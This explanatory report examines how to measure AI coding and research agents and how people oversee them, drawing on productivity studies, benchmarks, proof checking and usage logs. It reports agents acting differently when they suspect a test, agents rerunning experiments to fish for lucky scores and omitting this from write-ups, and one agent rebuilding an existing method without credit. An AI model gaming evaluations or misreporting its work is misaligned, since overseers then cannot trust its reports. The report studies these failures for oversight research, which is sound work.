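Company records avoid both the refusals and the guesswork. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

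The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Only part of that increase came from developers' own use of AI. The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that this use multiplied output by about 1.46. The company did not assign the tools at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Adopting AI initially raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones. The 12% increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

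Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Over the same period, however, the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests the company produced before, it now produced 310, and the number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly nine times as many. Reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the pull requests they reviewed.

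A steady revert rate is reassuring about failures that people notice quickly. It is weaker evidence about other failures because someone has to find a fault before they can undo it, which is also why the shop's log of unchecked tasks was misleading. He and colleagues rule out a sudden drop in quality but not slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

AI tools produce a much smaller gain when measured by finished software than by code changes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: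 autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

A manager would report a rise of 180% by counting commits but only 30% by counting releases. The researchers also found that new apps had become more common across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not increased. The new apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them.

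Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

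where X is the code coming in and H is the human effort at that stage, both starting at 1. Doubling X while H stays the same raises Y by 21%. Multiplying X by ten raises it by 26%, and no amount of further code would add even another percentage point.

The study cannot rule out that developers adopted AI just as they started a busy period, although similar comparisons for non-AI tools help check for this. It also covers little of the software that companies write for their own use. Releases and app usage are closer to what people want from software than lines of code are, but they don't measure how often an agent gets something wrong. A company could also release more often by reviewing less, which is partly how the company in He and colleagues' study kept up with its pull requests.

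### When a model recognises a test

Benchmarks also rely on an agent behaving the same way in a test as at work. Models may act differently when they think they are being tested, a problem called evaluation awareness. Some tests are easy to recognise as tests. In one task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work that Cognition quotes, the agent is told how fast its program must run and that a "hidden verifier" will check the program.

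In other cases, the model infers what the tests will check. While solving one SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly require. According to the reasoning that OpenAI published, it decided to add the parameter because "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The guess was right and helped it pass. On a real job, the same reasoning would have led the model to add a feature for tests that might not exist.

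This example mixes evaluation awareness with contamination, and it concerns only how a model gets a good score. The greater worry for oversight is an agent that follows rules more carefully when it suspects a test. Suppose an agent oversteps its permissions in 1% of the tasks it believes are tests and 10% of those it believes are real. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see it overstep in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% of cases, but it will overstep in 10% of the real tasks it recognises as real. It is also dangerous for an agent to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

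Researchers can measure separately whether a model recognises tests and whether recognising them changes its behaviour. To measure recognition, they can show the model records of tests and of real work and ask it which are which. To measure the effect, they can run the same task with and without signs that give a test away, such as made-up company names or a mention of grading. If behaviour changes, the signs affect it, but if it stays the same, the result is harder to interpret because the model may have recognised both versions as tests or neither.

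### Tests built from real traffic

A developer can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from requests that users have already sent to a deployed model. The developer takes a sample of past sessions, removes private details and cuts each session off just before the old model acted. The new model continues from that point, and people or another model grade what it does. If the sample is random, the failure rate should be a fair forecast for similar requests. The developer can check this forecast against the failure rate after release.

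Using logs from real work to test a new AI system is fairly simple for a chatbot that gives a single reply. It is much harder for an agent, because each action changes what happens next. Suppose the old agent opened a shop's order database, but the new one requests a list of refunds from the payment service instead. The log contains no response to that request. The developer has to rebuild the payment service as it was that day or have a model invent the response, and an implausible response may let the agent detect that it is in a test.

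Past traffic is also weak evidence about new kinds of work, because people give a more capable agent jobs they would not have given the old one. Rare failures are hard to rule out too, since by the rule of three that can take thousands of sessions without a failure. Tests drawn from real work can also be contaminated. Every task in SWE-bench Verified came from real work, and models had still seen some of the answers. A provider that trains on its users' sessions could contaminate its own tests in the same way.

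### Choosing a design for a particular decision

The online shop would need different evidence for different decisions. To choose between two models, it could compare them on a benchmark of recent, private tasks, but the winner's score would not measure how often that model fails on the shop's own code. To judge whether an agent's patches are good enough, the shop could do as METR did and mix some of them with patches by colleagues, then have its engineers review them without knowing who wrote each one. That would catch poor work and some bugs, but not the faults that appear only when customers start asking for refunds.

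A randomised trial could show whether agents save the shop time, provided that developers enter every task before they know whether they may use AI for it. Many developers would probably object, as METR's participants did. Company logs cover everyone and don't require developers' cooperation, but it is hard to use them to separate an agent's effect from other changes in the same month, and they omit failures that nobody found.

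None of the studies of real work compared how often agents fail on established and unfamiliar tasks. The shop could add this comparison to any of the four designs by having developers note, before each task starts, whether it is new to the agent, its supervisor or the shop. If developers note this afterwards, they may be more likely to call a task unfamiliar if it went wrong.

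## How agents perform on new problems

Novelty alone does not seem to make agents unreliable. An unsolved research problem is unfamiliar in every sense, because the agent cannot have seen the answer in training, its supervisor does not know it, and no organisation has a record of agents solving the problem. Yet in autumn 2026, AI systems settled several famous open questions in mathematics, while agents often did badly on new questions in AI research. One difference is that a computer can check a mathematical proof, but there is no comparable way to check the quality of a piece of research.

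### What a proof checker settles

In November 2026 Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, reported that OpenAI had released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that month, and that it had passed the proof checker Lean. The conjecture is about polyhedra, flat-sided shapes like the cube but in any number of dimensions. A path of at most three edges joins any two corners of a cube, and the conjecture held that such paths stay fairly short in higher dimensions. In October, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its Lean version to the next day.

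Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems.

A person still has to read the theorem, because the formal statement may not mean what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. A mistake in a definition can make a serious theorem trivially true in the same way. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook. In its natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0.

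A definition that is too loose could undermine a disproof by allowing counterexamples that mathematicians would not count as polyhedra. Even including or omitting the word "bounded" can matter a lot. Victor Klee and David Walkup disproved an earlier, stricter Hirsch conjecture in 1967, but only for polyhedra that may extend to infinity. The version for bounded polyhedra stood until Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010.

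A reviewer should also have Lean list the axioms a proof depends on. An agent could have added an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or filled a gap with Lean's placeholder for unfinished proofs, and either would appear in the list. These checks are much less work than refereeing a long proof, but reading the statement requires someone who knows the field, especially if the agent wrote its own definitions.

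An agent can be very unreliable and still useful if a checker can pick out its correct answers. Suppose each attempt at a proof independently has a 1% chance of being right. After 300 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one is right, and the checker will find it. Now suppose a person reviews the attempts instead, accepting all the right proofs but catching only 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the reviewer would accept 10 right proofs and 396 wrong ones.

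The published proofs are poor evidence of how often agents fail on new mathematics, because a laboratory can discard any number of failed attempts. They do show that failures on new work can do little harm.

Agents may also be better at this kind of work because of their training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a program can recognise success. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, credits reinforcement learning with driving gains in coding and mathematics and notes that it is harder to apply where success is less well defined.

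### A score that agents could inflate

AI research often has automatic scores, which might offer a similar check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training and to beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the processors used to train AI, and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

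On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and with similar training time, it achieved 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods Sol had access to. According to Owen and Bye, Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents' write-ups made these results look better than they were. When the agents could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances of a lucky score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms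 in detail without making clear how little those mechanisms contributed or how much came from earlier work. Owen and Bye do not go as far as calling the write-ups untrue, and they are unsure how far the agents meant to cheat.

A supervisor who compared the reported scores with the baseline would have been misled, even though the scores came from real measurements. Repeating each method a fixed number of times and counting every run would expose a lucky score, but only someone who knows the earlier research could recognize a borrowed idea.

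Epoch's further tests suggest that novelty explains only part of the failure. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning the method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of these attempts matched the published result, so the agents struggled to carry out the idea even when they didn't have to come up with it. The study covers only one method, though, and the percentages could be very different for another.

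### When the original authors judged the work

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with no score to improve. They asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the agents' work. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift in models that work with tables of data.

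The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPUs and full access to the web. They did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

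Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first approaches. They then tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

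These rejections matter for oversight because much of what a supervisor would normally check was fine. The code ran, a single script reproduced all the results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The serious faults were in which data the agents chose and how they interpreted the results. A supervisor who checked only the engineering could have approved both papers. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and few supervisors of unfamiliar work will know it that well.

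The agents had another copy of the model review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews raised many of the experts' objections, but mixed them with numerous minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better experiments. These results don't show whether a rejection from such a reviewer is a reliable signal that a person should step in, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

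An expert might have helped more by stepping in early. The agents gave up their best ideas in the first ten hours, when there was still time to send them back to collect better data. By the end, a reviewer could only reject the papers. Kirgis and colleagues did not test early intervention, so it is unclear whether the agents would have used the advice well.

It is also hard to know in advance what to watch. Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But of the eleven who answered another question, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in endless technical errors. A supervisor with that expectation would have spent a lot of time watching the engineering.

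Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

### Experiments where an agent beat the experts

Agents did much better in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well a model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, one part of what researchers call taste. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. Human experts had the same limit of 40 hours on one GPU and worked through the same coding agent, so a model could not beat them just by being a better programmer.

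Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them try each of eight tasks, and compared models with the best expert attempt on each task. They divided the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score by the time the model needed. This ratio averaged 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, the model would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

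Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and kept them private, so the tasks were new, and Opus 5.5 still did well. But each task came with a fixed problem, a score to improve and data for measuring progress, and scoring usually took under ten minutes. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and they did worst at this.

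TasteVal also made misleading reports difficult. It based the final score on test data that the model could not see, and an auditing agent checked every run for cheating. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from the current leading models.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in four of the tasks to test how much the results depended on seeing it. The ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the models would look better against experts who couldn't see it either.

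The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An agent could therefore honestly report a chance result as a discovery.

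None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component new to the research literature. TasteVal therefore shows that an agent can beat experts at choosing and combining known methods, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent can invent a method like SDPO.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They cite the two rejected papers, which come from a study all three co-wrote.

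Other results also suggest a gap. METR, which ran the trials of developers' speed, added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models could design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

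It is less clear whether the gap is growing, because showing growth requires comparable measurements from different times. The study by Kirgis and colleagues covers only mid-2026, but TasteVal's hidden-score tasks allow a rough comparison between an older and a newer model. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0, the ratio rose about eightfold with the score visible and about ninefold with it hidden. The absolute difference between the two conditions grew from 0.08 to 0.58, but the proportional gap hardly changed. The margins of error are wide, and the hidden-score tasks are only a little more open-ended than the originals, because someone still chose the problem and it still had a definite score.

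The distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks is also too coarse for deciding what to supervise. Epoch's agents and TasteVal's agents were both scored automatically, but their results were very different. Coding tests are automatic too, yet maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed them. For oversight, the more important question is how easily an agent can pass the check without doing what people wanted. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that there is a large gap, but these studies do not establish that it is growing.

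### Which steps still need a person

A person's judgement may be needed to frame the question, judge the result or check the agent's report of it. How much is needed depends on what checks are available.

| Kind of new work | Framing the question | Judging the result | Checking the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | An expert reads the formal statement and definitions | Lean checks the proof | A person compares the announcement with the theorem |
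| Experiments with an automatic score | A person chooses the problem and the score | The score does most of the work if it uses hidden data and repeated runs | A person looks for missing runs and borrowed ideas |
| Research without an agreed measure | An expert reviews the plan and the early results | An expert judges whether the work answers the question | An expert checks whether the conclusions follow from the experiments |

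Taylor (2026), who runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI systems' abilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them, and calls for public testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. Better tools could reduce the work of judging results, but someone would still have to specify what counts as success.

A supervisor who is new to the work can do some of these steps better than others. They need little knowledge of the field to ask how many runs the agent made and repeat the best one, but they need a lot to judge whether six failed signals justify giving up on all signals.

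The online shop's refund job is closest to the middle row. Automatic tests can check the agent's code, but someone who knows the refund policy has to decide what the tests require, and the agent should not be able to change them. Suppose a customer returns one of three items from an order that qualified for free delivery only because of its total price. If the policy does not cover this case, the agent might pick a rule, write a test for it and pass. The developer needs to notice that the agent has made a decision that the shop should make.

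## What usage records show

When the online shop's developer stopped the agent from running refund code against the live payment service, the agent's software probably logged the interruption. Usage records, the logs of what deployed agents and their users did, contain millions of such events. These records suggest that people who use an agent a lot individually approve fewer of its actions and interrupt it more often. They don't yet show whether people watch more closely when a task is new.

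### What a log contains

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a week of records from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, covering 13.5 million sessions in June 2026. Each session consists of turns, and a turn is one prompt from the user plus everything the agent does before it hands back control. Within a turn, the log shows when each call to the model or to a tool happened, how long it took and whether it succeeded. The researchers did not collect the prompts, the code, the model's answers or the details of the tool calls.

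A usage log is good for counting events. In this log, each prompt led to 6.6 model calls on average, and a tool failed in 9% of turns. But the log would look much the same whether the agent was renaming a function in a test file or rewriting the code that handles refunds, so it can't be used to tell whether someone should have been supervising the agent.

Public projects offer fuller records. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects 635,886 sessions of agents that run on GitHub's servers. Most include the prompt, the model's written reasoning and every tool call with its result. The resulting pull request shows only the finished change, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the agent ran the tests or what it did when they failed. The comment thread or instruction file behind a request can still be hard to extract reliably, and the dataset leaves out private code and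 agents that run on developers' own computers.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

### Sorting sessions without reading them

An agent's provider often holds the full text of its sessions, but privacy rules may stop staff from reading them. For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude read them instead and answer set questions about each case, such as how complex the goal was and whether a person seemed to be involved. The system also grouped similar tool calls to describe what agents were doing, and discarded any group with too few calls or customers.

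That protects customers, but it also hides unusual work. A job that only three firms have tried would not appear as a group, and such jobs are among the most likely to be unfamiliar. Staff also can't open the transcript to investigate a strange label.

It can also be hard to tell which requests belong to the same job. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because Claude Code is its own product. Other firms build their own agents, which send requests to Claude through an API, an interface for software. Suppose an insurer's agent reads a claim, looks up the policy, waits for a clerk's approval and issues a payment. Anthropic would receive several requests, mixed with those from the insurer's other agents, and would have no reliable way to group them into one job. If the clerk gives approval in the insurer's own software, Anthropic may not see it.

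Anthropic therefore analysed API traffic one tool call at a time, which gives long jobs more weight. Suppose nine customers each run a job with two tool calls and a person involved, and a tenth runs a job with 100 calls and nobody involved. People take part in 90% of the jobs but in only 18 of the 118 tool calls, or 15%.

### Obstacles to monitoring

Many organisations have these problems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, catalogued them for NIST, the US standards agency, which published the report as AI 800-4 in March. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a wider consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring:

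- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: does its infrastructure provide a consistent service?
- Human factors: how do people and the system interact, and is the system transparent to them?
- Security: is it vulnerable to attack or misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Oversight falls mostly under human factors, where Rao and colleagues found the widest range of problems. The topic also made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature, which they take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. Organisations know too little about who their users are, what they want to do and how their behaviour changes as they use a system. They also underuse the telemetry (automatically collected usage data) they already have. Asking users directly may not help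 much, since one workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

An agent's records may be spread across several systems that log different things. Agent identifiers, which are labels that show which agent took an action, could help connect these records, but they have no mature standard. Identifiers also create a privacy risk, because the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal its user even if the identifier does not. For much real work, nobody has a set of correct answers to compare with the agent's output. A log can show that a user accepted a change to the refund code without showing whether the change was right.

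The NIST report collects practitioners' views and does not measure how common each problem is. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, before the large studies of agent use in 2026. Those studies have started to use the neglected telemetry, but they still lack correct answers to compare the agents' work against.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action proceed automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

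Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users replace approval prompts with live monitoring, and their higher interruption rate is a sign that they are paying attention.

Most turns leave little time for live monitoring, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn, though this figure later fell somewhat. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and product changes contributed.

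People can intervene less without getting worse results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

In the API data, humans were involved in 67% of tool calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic suggests two reasons. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. Anthropic could not test the second reason because it can't measure how long an API user has worked with agents.

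Both percentages are upper bounds. When staff checked Claude's labels, it was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. If it did this for 20% of the calls without a person, the true figures would be about 84% and 59%. There could also be errors in the other direction, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

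In an API sample of nearly a million tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Some of those 8,000 actions may not have been real, since Anthropic could not tell, for instance, whether an agent's financial trades took place.

### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stops to consult its user. Anthropic found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. The table gives the most common reasons for each, as Claude classified them in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

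| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
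| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of these stops are weak evidence of the agent's judgement, since an agent without a password, for example, has to ask for it. Stops to offer a choice, clarify a request or seek approval are closer to escalation, and together they make up 59% of the stops.

It is unclear whether Claude Code asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect the figures. Asking twice as often on the most complex tasks may also be too little. If an agent fails ten times as often on those tasks, it asks only a fifth as many questions per failure. This is a realistic concern because models in some tests became more overconfident on harder tasks.

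Independent records are less favourable than Anthropic's data, in which the agent stopped more often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In these sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

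Part of the difference may come from how the studies count questions. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification uses a special tool for asking the user questions, and counting only uses of that tool would miss questions asked in ordinary text. Their sample is also unusual because it covers open-source developers who had installed a particular logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes it. Anthropic's sample is far larger, but outsiders can't inspect it.

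### Are experienced users really watching?

An interruption shows that someone was present, but not that they were watching for mistakes. Only 32% of interruptions supplied context or corrections. If that share is the same for experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. In the 91% of turns they don't interrupt, they may have watched and found nothing wrong, or they may not have been watching.

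The averages also don't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt. Suppose experienced users interrupt 5% of turns when automatic approval is on, the same rate as new users, and 11.7% when it is off. If 40% of sessions use automatic approval and all sessions are equally long, the overall rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 11.7%, or about 9%. That would match Anthropic's figure, even though experienced users would interrupt no more often than new users in the sessions where no one approves individual actions.

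Turning off approval prompts could raise the interruption rate even if people pay less attention, because they can no longer refuse an action at the prompt and have to interrupt the agent instead. Suppose new users refuse an action in 6% of turns and interrupt in another 5%. They would correct the agent in 11% of turns, more often than experienced users who never see a prompt and interrupt in 9%.

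The users may also differ. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Because Claude Code asks for approval by default, some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering a setting they would already have preferred.

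Heavy users often run several agents at once. In records from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, 86.6% of users in the most engaged 1% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth. Someone running four agents can still interrupt any one of them, but can't read all their output closely as it appears.

More experienced programmers accept more of what agents produce. Cursor found that the acceptance rate was about 6% higher, relative to the average, for each standard deviation of additional experience. Cursor suggests that experienced programmers may be better at using agents, better at judging the code or more careful to choose well-defined tasks. They could also be checking the code less carefully, and acceptance rates alone can't rule that out.

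The clearest sign in the records that users pay attention comes after the agent has finished. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. The figure is approximate because a small language model labelled the prompts, and it agreed with people only 79% of the time on whether a prompt was this kind of pushback. Some of the corrections were also changes of mind. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and refined it as they went.

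People also seem to pay attention to plans. The tool call that ends Claude Code's planning phase made up 0.1% of all tool calls in the data from Baumann and colleagues, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. These users stepped in before the agent changed any code, when intervening takes little effort. Intervening at this point also doesn't require live monitoring, because Claude Code pauses to present its plan.

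But how often people intervene is a poor measure of what they catch, because they can correct an agent often and still miss many flaws. People interrupted and pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote nearly all the code or shared the work with them. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.15 when the work was shared. This does not prove that supervision was worse, since a single scanner rule produced a third of all the findings and the projects may have differed in other ways.

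Anthropic's explanation is therefore plausible for some users, but its figures fit several other explanations equally well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that developers review approval requests less closely if they watch the agent and interrupt it. Testing this would require records of each person's refusals, interruptions and later corrections, ideally from before and after they switched on automatic approval.

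### Who makes the decisions

Another way to study oversight is to ask who made the decisions in a session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session, divided them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and judged who made each one. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

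Claude took about eight actions per prompt for people who kept control of execution and about 16 for those who left planning to it. This suggests that many people set the direction and leave the details to the agent. That arrangement works if the dangerous choices are in the plan, but in the shop's refund job they were not.

Claude also rated each person's expertise at the task, from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. An experienced engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to follow.

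This rating is the closest these records come to measuring whether a task is new to the supervisor. Novices' prompts typically led to five actions, and experts' prompts to twelve. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% more actions. Experts' prompts therefore led to about 41% more actions than novices', compared with 140% more in the raw figures, so most of the raw difference seems to come from something other than expertise.

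The runs may be shorter because people give an agent less freedom when they know less about the task. Or novices may ask for smaller tasks or give instructions that the agent can't do much with. The study does not measure how carefully people checked the results.

People with more expertise also tended to succeed more often. The strictest measure, verified success, required Claude to judge that the person had achieved their aim and to find firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%.

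These gaps may be partly circular, because asking the agent to verify its work both raises a person's expertise rating and produces the test results that count as evidence of success. A gap remains on a looser measure, at least partial success, which depends less on such evidence. The rate is 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for intermediate users and above. On both measures, most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. A supervisor may therefore need a working knowledge of the task more than deep mastery, although the study can't show whether the finished code worked later.

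Job titles seem to matter less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This is relevant because more non-developers are using coding agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that since August 2025 their number has grown 137-fold among individual users of Codex, its coding agent, and 189-fold among organisational users. Many of them will know the business problem well but be unable to judge the code.

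### Why complexity can't stand in for novelty

Complex tasks are not always unfamiliar, so the drop from 87% to 67% doesn't show that people supervise unfamiliar work less. The table gives two invented patterns of human involvement that both produce Anthropic's averages.

| Tool calls | Share of calls at that level of complexity | Involvement if people check unfamiliar work more | Involvement if they check it less |
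|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, established | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Simple, unfamiliar | 20% | 95% | 79% |
| **All simple** | 100% | **87%** | **87%** |
| Complex, established | 65% | 60% | 74% |
| Complex, unfamiliar | 35% | 80% | 54% |
| **All complex** | 100% | **67%** | **67%** |

People may follow the common advice and get more involved when the work is new, or they may get less involved. Anthropic's figures are consistent with both patterns, as is the finding that Claude asks more questions on complex tasks.

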